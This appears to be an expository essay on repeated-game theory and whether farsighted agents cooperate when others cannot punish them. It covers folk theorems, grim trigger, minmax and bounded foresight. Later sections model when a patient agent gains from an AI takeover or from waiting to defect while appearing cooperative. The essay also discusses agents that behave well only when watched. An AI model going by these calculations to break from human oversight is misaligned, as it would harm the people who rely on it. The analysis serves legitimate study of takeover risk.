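# Do capable, farsighted agents cooperate reliably, or only when others hold power?

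## The question, and the games used to study it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. One of its central problems is cooperation, which means acting for joint benefit when acting otherwise would bring a larger immediate gain. A grocer cooperates when he gives full weight to a customer who would never notice a shortfall. If he puts a little less in each bag, he defects, which means he takes the immediate gain at the other side's expense. Economists, political scientists and biologists have all tried to explain why some grocers are honest when nobody is checking.

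Foresight is a common explanation for cooperation. Cheating brings a gain today but loses business later, so an agent clever enough to look far ahead will see that honesty benefits it more. In *Ethics for Machines* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Hall argued that a longer planning horizon generally leaves a machine better off, and that when other minds are intelligent too, underhanded conduct will probably be discovered and "come back to haunt you". Hall thought it reasonable to expect that within 50 years people would be learning their morals from AIs.

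Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a bolder version. Thompson imagines a machine that is far more capable than any person, gives no weight to human welfare, and can be neither punished nor escaped. If it is patient enough, it still leaves people part of what they produce, because taking everything now would leave less to take later. Thompson compares the machine to a rational autocrat. The outcome is grim, but it falls well short of catastrophe.

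Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It promises to spend a good share of the universe's resources on human flourishing if people let it grow. Once it has grown, nobody can punish it for breaking its word, so looking further ahead gives it no reason to keep the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to the European powers that drove Native American tribes off land guaranteed by treaty once the tribes could no longer resist.

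The two camps are closer than they look on the ordinary case, since Hall's argument already relies on other minds that can discover a cheat and, as Hall puts it, "get back at you". They disagree about whether foresight still favours cooperation when those other minds have lost that ability.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most work on the question starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs on the left of each cell below are from *The Evolution of Cooperation* by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984). Those on the right are the normalised payoffs that economists now use to compare versions of the game.

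| Payoff to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, normalised to 1 | 0, normalised to −ℓ |
| You defect | 5, normalised to 1 + g | 1, normalised to 0 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So you defect, and the other player, reasoning the same way, defects too. You each get 1 when you could each have had 3. More intelligence would not help, because the argument for defecting is already correct.

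The normalised form keeps this structure but removes the arbitrary units. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, subtracts the payoff for mutual defection from every payoff, then divides by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Mutual cooperation becomes 1 and mutual defection 0. Two quantities can still vary. The first, g, is the extra a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the second, ℓ, is the loss a player suffers by cooperating with a defector. Axelrod's game has g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. In the prison story as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, both prisoners serve two years if they stay silent and three if they inform on each other, while a lone informer serves one year and the betrayed partner four. This gives g = 1 and ℓ = 1, so the temptation to defect is the same as in Axelrod's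 game, but the loss from cooperating with a defector is twice as large.

Researchers usually also require that taking turns at exploiting each other yield a lower average payoff than steady cooperation, which in normalised terms means g − ℓ must be less than 1. The players need not have the same g and ℓ, or even measure their payoffs in comparable units. In Axelrod's example, a journalist gets another inside story and a bureaucrat gets a policy argument into print.

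### What repetition adds

A repeated game is the same game played over many rounds, so players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Repetition does not help sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because they have no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they gain nothing by cooperating then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

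That argument fails when the players don't know which round will be the last. If they might always meet again, each can make its next move depend on the other's last one. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A harsher strategy, permanent retaliation, cooperates until the other player defects once and then always defects. Axelrod wrote that the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present", and "the shadow of the future" is now the standard term for how expected later rounds influence what an agent does now.

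The discount factor δ measures that shadow as a number from 0 to 1, the weight of the next round relative to this one. Axelrod explained that later rounds count for less because players tend to value distant payoffs less and because the relationship may end if somebody moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose g = 1 and the other player responds to any defection by never cooperating again. Cooperating throughout earns 1 a round. Defecting earns 2 immediately and 0 in every later round. With δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 10 and defection 2. With δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth only about 1.33, so future payoffs count for too little to deter defection. Folk theorems extend this kind of calculation to a very wide class of games.

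Patience gives an agent a reason to cooperate here only because the other player's strategy is conditional, meaning that they will notice a defection and respond to it. If the other player always defects or always cooperates, whatever the agent does, the best reply is to defect at every value of δ.

Axelrod explicitly stated some assumptions that later users of the model often forget. The players cannot make enforceable promises. Neither can run away or eliminate the other, so each "retains the ability to cooperate or defect on each move". These simplifications are harmless in a tournament between computer programs, but most of the dispute between Hall's camp and that of Yudkowsky and Soares depends on them, because a player who can eliminate the other can also end the repeated game.

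### Patience, planning depth, capability and power

People who call an agent "farsighted" may mean that it cares about the future or that it can foresee it. The discount factor measures how much an agent cares about the future, while planning depth is how many moves ahead it can work out consequences. Hall illustrates planning depth with early chess programs, which searched a fixed number of moves ahead. Such a program would take a pawn with its queen, despite giving full weight to losing a queen, because the recapture lay just beyond the point where its search stopped. Conversely, a gambler may be able to describe next year's ruin in detail and still place the bet.

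Patience and foresight can have opposite effects on cooperation. In a game that both players know will last exactly 100 rounds, a player who can plan ten rounds ahead does not foresee the end until about round 90, and may cooperate until then. A player who can plan all 100 rounds has a reason to defect from the first round, if it expects the other player to reason just as deeply. Raising δ would not create this reason to defect.

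General capability is broader still, covering skill at solving many kinds of problems. Some philosophers suspect that it leads to cooperation. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) suggests that general intelligence and responsiveness to ethical considerations may have a common source, so that removing the ethics from a highly intelligent system would damage its intelligence. On this account, humans reached their level of intelligence largely by building communities that solve problems together. Railton also concedes that manipulative people can be clever and do well for a long time by exploiting a community that others maintain. The link between capability and cooperation is therefore a hypothesis to test, since it does not follow from the meaning of "capable". Cooperation does not require much capability either, as Axelrod applied the same model to bacteria.

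Power is an agent's ability to change what others get, together with their inability to change what it gets. It depends on the relationship as much as on the agent, so a brilliant prisoner has little power over a dull guard. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between people and AI and treats capability separately from the sources of power. Capability is how much the AI can achieve with a given stock of resources. Separate numbers describe how well it manages without human help, how much each side can hurt the other, and how much bargaining strength it draws from things like patience and speed. In Mohseni's terms, people have leverage over the AI if it depends on what they supply or if they can impose costs that are large by its own standards. Mohseni assumes that growing capability erodes both kinds of leverage and gives reasons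 for expecting this, but does not derive it from the model. Treating it as an assumption seems right, because whether greater capability brings greater power could differ between systems.

### The worst the others can do

Game theorists use the minmax payoff to measure how much a threat is worth. Mihai Manea's MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (2016), define it as the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who knows their actions in advance and makes the best reply. In the normalised prisoner's dilemma, the worst the other side can do is defect, and the player's best reply is also to defect, which gives 0. The minmax payoff is 0 and not −ℓ because nobody can force a player to keep cooperating with a defector.

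A mill owner and a workforce can play the same game. The owner cooperates by paying the agreed wage and defects by withholding it. The workers cooperate by working and defect by striking. Each side gets 1 a round when both cooperate. While the mill needs its workers, a strike leaves the owner with 0. If the owner then installs machines that earn 0.8 a round without workers, a strike leaves the owner with 0.8. The workers are as organised and as willing to strike as before, and the owner is just as patient, but the punishment has shrunk from 1 a round to 0.2, and it would be zero if the machines earned 1.

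The workers have a minmax payoff too, and it may differ from what they had before the mill came. If the owner can evict them from their cottages, a quarrel may leave them worse off than if the two sides had never met. Mohseni makes the same distinction between a party's position if bargaining breaks down and its position with no interaction. A peaceful settlement between unequal parties can be acceptable to both as an alternative to a breakdown and still leave the weaker one poorer than it was at the start.

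### Cooperation from incentive and cooperation from care

So far the only reason to cooperate has been what the other side will do next, but an agent may also care how the other side fares. Mohseni separates these two reasons by asking what would happen if the AI did not care about people. Mohseni calls the relationship an exchange mutualism if both sides would still do better together than apart, and a care mutualism if it benefits both only because the AI cares.

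Care works by changing the payoffs. Go back to Axelrod's game, with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, and suppose that a player adds to its own payoff 0.7 times the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, while defecting is worth 2 − 0.35 = 1.65. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −0.5 + 1.4 = 0.9 and defecting is worth 0. Cooperation wins both times, in a single round, with no future and no threat. With a weight of 0.5 instead, the player would go back to defecting on a cooperator, so a fair amount of care can coexist with betrayal. (The sum assumes that the two players' payoffs share a unit, which the bare game does not require.)

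Game theorists insist that the payoffs already include whatever concern the players have for each other. If the payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, that concern was not enough to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even two altruists can face the dilemma if they have different ideas of the good.

An agent's behavior may not reveal its motive. While defection would bring punishment, the caring agent and the calculating one make the same moves, so even a long record of good conduct fits both. A test that removes the punishment may not distinguish them either, because a calculating agent with good foresight will behave well if it suspects that somebody is watching and will act on the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an agent to a used-car salesman who deals honestly with mechanics, who can tell whether a car works, and cheats the customers who cannot.

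Good behaviour when there is truly no punishment does not prove care either, since it may be habit. Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honour this way. They argue that natural selection gave people a general distaste for cheating because this was easier than making them work out each time whether their reputation was at risk. Hall suggested that a rule such as "honesty is the best policy" could have a similar effect in a machine. Observing weaker agents gives only indirect evidence about whether such a rule would survive in an agent able to revise its own rules.

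### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems about repeated games show which outcomes are possible for players with given payoffs and a given δ, but they are poor predictors of which one will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that when players are patient enough, both cooperation and defection can be part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Philosophers can ask whether an agent that no one can punish would still have a reason to cooperate, a question the theorems leave out. Even if a sound argument showed that it would, actual agents might not act on that reason.

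Experiments with people help show which equilibrium players reach. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to observe how much weight a firm or a government gives to next year, or how likely it thinks the relationship is to last. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets that likelihood by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. The players know the odds, so a 0.9 chance of another round stands in for δ = 0.9. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. It isolates the shadow of the future very well. It is less useful for studying power, since the stakes are small, the session ends the same afternoon, and no participant can ruin another.

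Historical cases offer ruinous stakes and real gaps in power, but no experimental control. A strong state may have kept a treaty for a century out of patience, fear of a third party, or decency, and historians can seldom tell which from the archive. Motives are similarly hard to identify in animal studies, though these show how far cooperation can go with very little planning.

In a simulation, the researcher knows every rule and can change one at a time, so cause and effect are clear. The results hold for the strategies and options that the researcher included. Hall's case for moral machines drew on Axelrod's computer tournaments. No program in those tournaments could eliminate its partner, so we cannot learn from them what a program with that option would have done.

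Language models are the closest existing systems to the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. A researcher can run the same model through a game thousands of times, changing only the payoffs, the time horizon or the balance of power. But the models' training text includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that cooperates may be repeating the textbook answer. It may also behave differently when it has real power over someone than when a prompt only describes such power.

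## What the folk theorems prove about patience

Grim trigger is a strategy of permanent retaliation, in which one defection ends all cooperation. No response to a defection in the prisoner's dilemma is harsher, because it leaves the defector with the minmax payoff of 0 from then on. If a player would still defect against grim trigger, no milder threat will stop them, so it is the natural strategy for testing how much cooperation patience can sustain.

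### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose both players use grim trigger in the normalised game. A player who keeps cooperating earns 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 1 + g now. From the next round on the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round brings 0. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + g altogether, and cooperation can last if

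1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 + g) − δ(1 + g). Moving the terms around gives δ(1 + g) ≥ g, and so

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

This one comparison covers a defection in any round, since the future looks the same from each round of an open-ended game.

With g = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third, where cooperating and defecting are both worth 1.5. At δ = 0.3 cooperation is worth about 1.43, so the player defects. At δ = 0.4 it is worth about 1.67, so the player cooperates. Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation is larger: the threshold is 0.5 when g = 1 and 0.8 when g = 4. But g/(1 + g) is below 1 for any finite g, so a sufficiently patient player cooperates however large the finite temptation is.

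Making an agent slightly more patient may change nothing or a great deal, depending on whether the change carries it across a threshold. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which that threshold is a discount factor of one half. Below it, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. At one half, many other equilibria appear at once, including lasting cooperation.

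δ also reflects the chance that there is a next round, so an agent that values tomorrow as much as today can still have a low δ. If it has only a one-in-four chance of meeting the same partner again, its δ is 0.25, and with g = 0.5 it defects.

### From one threat to a general theorem

Game theorists knew by the 1950s that threats of this kind could sustain many outcomes besides cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They called the result the folk theorem because nobody had published a proof. The weakness of the early version was that an equilibrium could rest on a threat nobody would want to carry out, since an equilibrium only requires that no player gain by departing from it alone. A shopkeeper who threatens to burn down his own shop if anyone steals an apple may deter every thief who believes him, but he has no reason to carry out the threat once an apple is stolen.

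Theorists exclude such threats by requiring a perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point onward, including points reached only if somebody breaks the agreement. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, extended the reasoning to other games. Suppose a game has a one-shot equilibrium that pays a player y, and the players would like to sustain some arrangement that pays v, which is more than y, in every round. They keep to the arrangement until somebody departs from it and then play the one-shot equilibrium forever. If the most a player can get by departing is d, the player keeps to the arrangement when

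v/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δy/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − y).

Because v is greater than y, the fraction is less than 1, so a high enough δ always satisfies the condition. Setting d = 1 + g, v = 1 and y = 0 gives the grim-trigger condition. Friedman explicitly considered only equilibrium in the ordinary sense, but the strategies also form a perfect equilibrium.

This punishment is only as harsh as the one-shot equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, no punishment could be harsher, since mutual defection already holds each player to the minmax payoff. In many other games, the players could hurt a defector more, though this would often lower their own payoffs too. Fudenberg and Maskin asked whether patient players would carry out these punishments. If so, patient players could sustain any feasible payoffs above everyone's minmax, a larger set than Friedman's.

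Players who punish others may need to be threatened with punishment themselves, because punishing can hurt them too. In one of their examples, a player must accept −2 a round to hold the other to 0. The punisher will do this only under threat of a longer punishment for refusing. Whoever imposes that longer punishment also suffers, and must be threatened with one that is longer still. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had shown that such a chain of threats works for players who do not discount the future. With any discounting, the chain can break down, because distant rounds count for so little that lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to its severity.

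For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin found a simpler scheme that always works if δ is high enough. If either player departs from the arrangement, the players hold each other to the minmax for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. If either departs during the punishment, the punishment starts over. Refusing to take part only postpones the return to better payoffs, so both players complete the punishment.

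Under this scheme, patient players can also forgive sooner. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, one round of mutual defection is enough punishment, since the defector gains 0.5 now but loses a discounted payoff of 0.9 in the next round. At δ = 0.4, the defector would lose only 0.4 from one round, so the punishment has to last two rounds.

With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition. In one example, three people each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by making different choices, so everyone's minmax is 0. But the two punishers also get 0, and any later reward for them would reward the person they punished by the same amount. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no perfect equilibrium of this game has an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Their full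 dimensionality condition excludes such games by requiring that the set of payoffs above the minmax have as many dimensions as there are players. The group can then reward the punishers without rewarding the person they punished.

### What the theorems require

Taken together, the results rest on these conditions:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| δ is above a threshold that depends on the game and on the outcome | The immediate gain outweighs all later losses |
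| The players do not know of a last round | Cooperation can unravel from the end |
| Each player can observe what the others did | A defection may bring no response |
| Every player gets more than their minmax payoff | The others have no punishment that would leave the player worse off |
| With three or more players, payoffs satisfy full dimensionality | Punishers may have no reason to punish |

Informal arguments about foresight usually give too little attention to whether cheating is noticed. Suppose the earlier grocer, who can put a little less in each bag, has a customer who notices a short bag with probability q and then never returns. One short bag gains the grocer g and costs him, on average, q times the value of all later rounds, or qδ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if that cost is at least g, which means δ ≥ g/(g + q). With g = 0.5 and a customer who notices every time, the threshold is one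 third, as before. If the customer notices one short bag in ten, the threshold rises to five sixths. A grocer with δ = 0.8 would be honest with the first customer and cheat the second.

The problem is worse when luck also affects results, because an honest player can then look like a cheat. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Maskin on two-player games of this kind, in which the equilibria available to almost perfectly patient players can differ sharply from those available to perfectly patient ones. Fudenberg and Maskin's own theorem requires players to observe each other's actual moves, but they need not know the probabilities behind a randomised choice.

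The minmax condition fails for any player who does as well after cooperation breaks down as before, as the mill owner does once the machines earn 1 a round.

### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Both players defecting forever is also a perfect equilibrium at every value of δ, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect. Two agents with δ = 0.99 can therefore be stuck defecting even though neither is making a mistake.

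Patient players can also sustain lopsided arrangements. Let g and ℓ both be 0.5, and suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Bob cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. Ann averages 0.25 a round and Bob averages 1.25. Both do better than 0, so a folk theorem applies and the arrangement can last if the players are patient enough.

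Bob needs very little patience for this, since he will keep cooperating in the odd rounds if his δ is at least about 0.26. Ann needs a δ of at least about 0.77. If she cared less about the future, she would defect in a round when Bob cooperated, collect a payoff of 1.5 and let the relationship collapse. Ann's patience therefore makes her exploitable. If both were patient enough, Bob could defect in almost two rounds out of three before she would do better to walk away. Greater patience lets players achieve more together, but it also leads them to put up with more.

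Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists have often dealt with it by assuming that players will settle on an efficient equilibrium, one in which no player could do better without another doing worse. The theorems do not support that assumption, since they show only which outcomes are possible.

### How much trust cooperation needs

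The grim-trigger condition does not contain ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, even though this loss is what most people worry about before trusting a stranger. It drops out because the calculation assumes that each player already knows the other is using grim trigger. Without that knowledge, whether cooperation is worthwhile also depends on ℓ.

Suppose a player thinks that the partner will either use grim trigger or always defect, and is choosing between the same two strategies. The total payoffs are:

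| Your strategy | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

If the two possibilities seem equally likely, grim trigger is worth half of 1/(1 − δ) − ℓ, and always defecting is worth half of 1 + g. Grim trigger is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ, so δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

With g = ℓ = 0.5, the threshold rises from one third to one half. It rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for Axelrod's payoffs, and from one half to two thirds for the prison story, where ℓ is larger. One laboratory game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey had g = 1 and ℓ = 8, so its threshold is 0.9, although the ordinary grim-trigger condition requires only 0.5.

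The even odds are a convention, borrowed from a standard way of comparing equilibria in coordination games. The same comparison can run the other way, starting from δ and finding how confident a player must be that the partner is using grim trigger. If p is that probability, grim trigger is at least as good as always defecting when p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g). With g = 0.5, the smallest p that satisfies this is:

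| δ | Confidence needed if ℓ = 0.5 | Confidence needed if ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 32% |

This is probably the best theoretical argument for expecting farsighted agents to cooperate. For a player with a long future, it can be worthwhile to risk one bad round on a partner who will probably defect, because the loss comes only once and the gains from a cooperative partner continue. In laboratory experiments, too, cooperation rates are high only when players need fairly little confidence in their partners for cooperation to be worth the risk. But patience only reduces how much confidence an agent needs and doesn't make the agent more confident. Two very patient agents will still defect if each is certain that the other will.

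The comparison also covers only these two strategies. A partner might instead cooperate for a while and then cheat, or insist on an arrangement like Bob's. A player needs a belief about how likely each of these is, and δ does not determine that belief.

### When looking further ahead hurts

So far the players have not been able to foresee a last round. When they know which round is last, cooperation unravels from the end by backward induction. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) states that the only equilibrium outcome is then defection by everyone in every period. This holds even with a million rounds and perfect patience (δ = 1). Two players who reason all the way back from the end then give up a million each in payoff, although each is playing a best response to the other.

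Besides a deadline, this conclusion requires the one-shot game to have only one equilibrium, so that nothing the players do earlier can affect the last round. If it has several, players can reward good behaviour by moving to a better one at the end, and results like the folk theorem hold again. The payoffs must also stay the same from round to round. Milchtaich and Weiss study players for whom a history of cooperation makes defection less and less attractive. Late in the game, such players no longer want to defect against a cooperator, so the prospect of losing that late cooperation can deter defection in the first round.

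Finally, each player has to be sure about the other. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in the early 1980s that a small doubt about the opponent could support cooperation for most of a long finite game. Fudenberg and Maskin generalised the idea, and their method allows a simple calculation. Suppose each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is a "crazy" type who follows grim trigger to the end, regardless of payoff. Let g = ℓ = 0.5, with no discounting.

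A sane player who defects with n rounds left gets at most 1.5, because both sides then expect only more defection. A sane player who cooperates until the other defects gets n if the partner is crazy, and otherwise at worst loses 0.5 once and then gets 0. With a 1% chance that the partner is crazy, cooperating is better if 0.01n − 0.99 × 0.5 is at least 1.5, which is true whenever 200 or more rounds remain. A game of 1,000 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which two sane players cooperate for at least the first 800. Each has reason to act like the crazy type, because doing so keeps the other unsure which type it faces.

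A doubt this small is easy to believe in, so the result is reassuring about deadlines. It is less reassuring about cooperation in general, because cooperation depends on what the doubt is about. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that changing the kind of craziness, while keeping its probability tiny, can support any outcome the folk theorem allows in the endless two-player game.

### Limits on complexity and foresight

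Cooperation might also survive because players cannot use strategies complicated enough to unravel it. Abraham Neyman proved a result of this kind in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The players still maximise their payoffs strictly and know everything about the game, but each must carry out its strategy with a finite automaton, a very simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton's current state determines its move and, together with the other player's move, its next state. Always defecting takes one state. Grim trigger takes two, one for "nobody has defected yet" and one for "somebody has". Cooperating until round 100 and then defecting takes about 100 states, because the automaton has to count the rounds.

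Cooperation can survive even when the machines have enough states to count to the last round. Neyman restates the theorem in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*: for any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds T, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 2 and a million rounds, if that is long enough, the range runs from a thousand states to a trillion. Most machines in this range have enough states to count to a million. In the equilibrium constructions, the players prevent this by making cooperation depend on a long and intricate sequence of moves, which each machine must follow exactly and which uses up the states it would need for counting.

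Cooperation of this kind disappears when the machines are big enough. Neyman also shows that if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as for players with no limit, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection throughout. A machine with 2^T states can store a separate instruction for every sequence of moves the other player might make over T rounds. For 100 rounds that is about 10^30 states, so being moderately clever is not enough to put an agent outside the theorem. But the theorem limits only how complex a strategy a player can carry out, not how much the player can reason about it. A player who works out the whole backward induction in a few lines can carry out its conclusion with a single state. Permanent defection is therefore an equilibrium for these bounded players too, and the theorem shows that cooperation is possible as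 well.

Philippe Jehiel limits foresight directly, in models where a player forecasts only the next few rounds, including its own moves, and has learned from experience to forecast them correctly. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel 2003) illustrates this with one person choosing alone. The person can take 1 and stop, or continue along a path that yields 0, then 0, then a choice between 2 and −1. A person who saw the whole path would continue and collect the 2. The shortsighted person correctly foresees the two zeros but makes no forecast about the final choice, gives its two results equal weight, and values the path at one half. That person therefore takes the 1, and because no other player is involved, limited foresight only lowers the payoff.

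Between two players, limited foresight can instead favor cooperation. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel 2001) considers repeated games in which each player's assessment of what lies beyond the forecast varies at random with the player's state of mind. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this can produce paths of pure cooperation but not paths of pure defection, which the folk theorems allow. *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel 1998) suggests that cooperation may be easier to sustain when players are not too patient, contrary to the standard theory. These results show that more foresight and more patience need not bring more cooperation. They don't show that shortsighted agents cooperate in general, because they depend on short but correct forecasts and on particular assumptions about how players assess everything later.

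Jehiel takes the limit on foresight as given, but players might learn to look further. In Heller's *Three steps ahead* (2015), they choose how far ahead to look. The game's length is uncertain, and a player with foresight k learns when it will end k rounds before it does. Each player also has some chance of seeing how much foresight the other has. If everyone looks k steps ahead, a player who looks k + 1 steps ahead does better by defecting one round earlier. Players would therefore seem to keep extending their foresight and cooperating less.

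Heller instead finds a stable mixture in which some players look one step ahead, others look three, and everyone cooperates until close to the end. The one-step players lose a point by cooperating in the second-to-last round, when a three-step player defects. But a three-step player who recognises a one-step partner can safely cooperate for one round longer than with another three-step player, because the partner's visible shortsightedness works like a promise not to defect early. Both players benefit from the extra round of cooperation.

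The balance holds only if players can see each other's foresight some of the time, but not almost always. If they hardly ever can, being shortsighted brings too little benefit to make up for the lost point. The mixture also breaks down if they almost always can, and players again compete to look further ahead and defect sooner.

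## What happens in theory when one side cannot be punished

Every threat in a folk theorem depends on the offender having something to lose. Most agents fall somewhere between the mill owner whose machines have fully replaced the workers and an owner whom a strike would ruin. A small model illustrates the effect of patience across this range, though it reduces everything about the other side to a single number.

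### The payoff after breaking off

A strong agent gets 1 in every round in which it cooperates. It can also break off, which brings G once and then w in every later round, where w is what it gets after the others have done their worst. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), and breaking off is worth G + δw/(1 − δ). After multiplying both by 1 − δ, we find that the agent cooperates only if

1 ≥ (1 − δ)G + δw.

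When G is above 1 and w is below it, this means δ ≥ (G − 1)/(G − w), which is Friedman's condition in different letters. Friedman considered only players who do worse after a breakdown, but here w can take any value. With G = 1.5, the results are:

| w | δ needed for cooperation | Value of breaking off at δ = 0.9 (cooperating is worth 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5/6 | 9.6 |
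| 1 | No δ below 1 is enough | 10.5 |

An agent with δ = 0.8 cooperates in the first two rows and breaks off in the last two, although neither its patience nor the immediate temptation has changed. When w = 1, breaking off gains the agent an extra 0.5 now and loses it nothing later, so caring more about later rounds gives it no reason to cooperate.

w can be low without punishment. People cannot punish Thompson's machine, which holds back only because it depends on what they produce. If it becomes able to replace what they supply, w rises towards 1 and the restraint disappears, even though people's ability to punish the machine has not changed.

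The others may also be able to keep the strong agent cooperating by offering it a larger share. Suppose that working together produces 2 a round, which the two sides have been splitting equally, and that the strong agent's w rises to 1.2. With G = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, it will keep cooperating for any share of at least 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.23, which leaves up to 0.77 for the others. Cooperation can therefore survive the loss of the power to punish while there is still a surplus to share, but on worse terms for the others. If w reached 2.1, the agent would need a share of 2.04, which is more than the two sides produce together, so no split would keep it cooperating.

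### When breaking off costs now and pays later

In the table, breaking off was tempting because of the immediate gain. Seizing power usually works the other way round, because fighting brings immediate losses and the rewards come later. A coup or an AI takeover may have this form. If G = 0.5, the agent gets half its usual payoff in the round when it breaks off, and if w = 2, it gets twice its usual payoff in every later round. With these values, it cooperates only if 1 ≥ 0.5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which means δ ≤ 1/3.

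At δ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 1.25 and the takeover 1, so the agent leaves the others alone. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 10 and the takeover 18.5, so the agent takes over. The others are safe from an impatient agent here because it will not make the investment. A patient agent gives more weight to later rounds, which favoured cooperation before but now favours conflict.

| | w below 1 | w above 1 |
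|---|---|---|
| G above 1 | Only agents with a high enough δ cooperate | No agent cooperates |
| G below 1 | Every agent cooperates | Only agents with a low enough δ cooperate |

As δ approaches 1, G drops out of the condition, and what remains is whether w is greater than 1. An extremely farsighted agent therefore cooperates or not according to what it could get without the others. (This is true only of an agent that cares about nothing but its own payoff. Philosophers have proposed moral reasons for restraint that would apply even to an agent nobody could punish.)

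This pattern holds even if the takeover can fail. Suppose that it succeeds with probability p and leaves the agent with 0 a round if it fails. If the agent cares only about its average payoff, w is 2p. No agent attempts a takeover if p is 50% or less. At 51%, w is 1.02, and only the most patient agents, those with δ above about 0.96, attempt one. At 60%, the threshold falls to about 0.71.

A patient agent may also wait for a better time to break off. Suppose w would be 0.5 if the agent broke off in any of the first 19 rounds and 2 if it broke off in round 20 or later. An agent with δ = 0.9 then does best by cooperating for 19 rounds and breaking off in the twentieth. Until then, it behaves the same as an agent that will never break off.

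### Moves that nobody can undo

The folk theorems in the last section apply to players who face the same game every round, but a takeover changes the game. Theorists study such changes with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each round has a state, such as how much land each side holds, and the state determines what the players can gain. Their moves affect the next state.

Dutta (1995) proved a folk theorem for games of this kind in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*. In the economists Peski and Wiseman's summary, the game has a finite number of states, the players observe each other's moves, and very patient players can get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give everyone at least their minmax payoff.

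The proof works only if, as δ approaches 1, neither the set of feasible payoffs nor any player's minmax depends on the state in which play starts. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) gives a condition that guarantees this. Whatever any one player does, the others must be able to move the game from any state to any other with positive probability. In one of the paper's examples, firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting, so a market leader cannot make its lead permanent.

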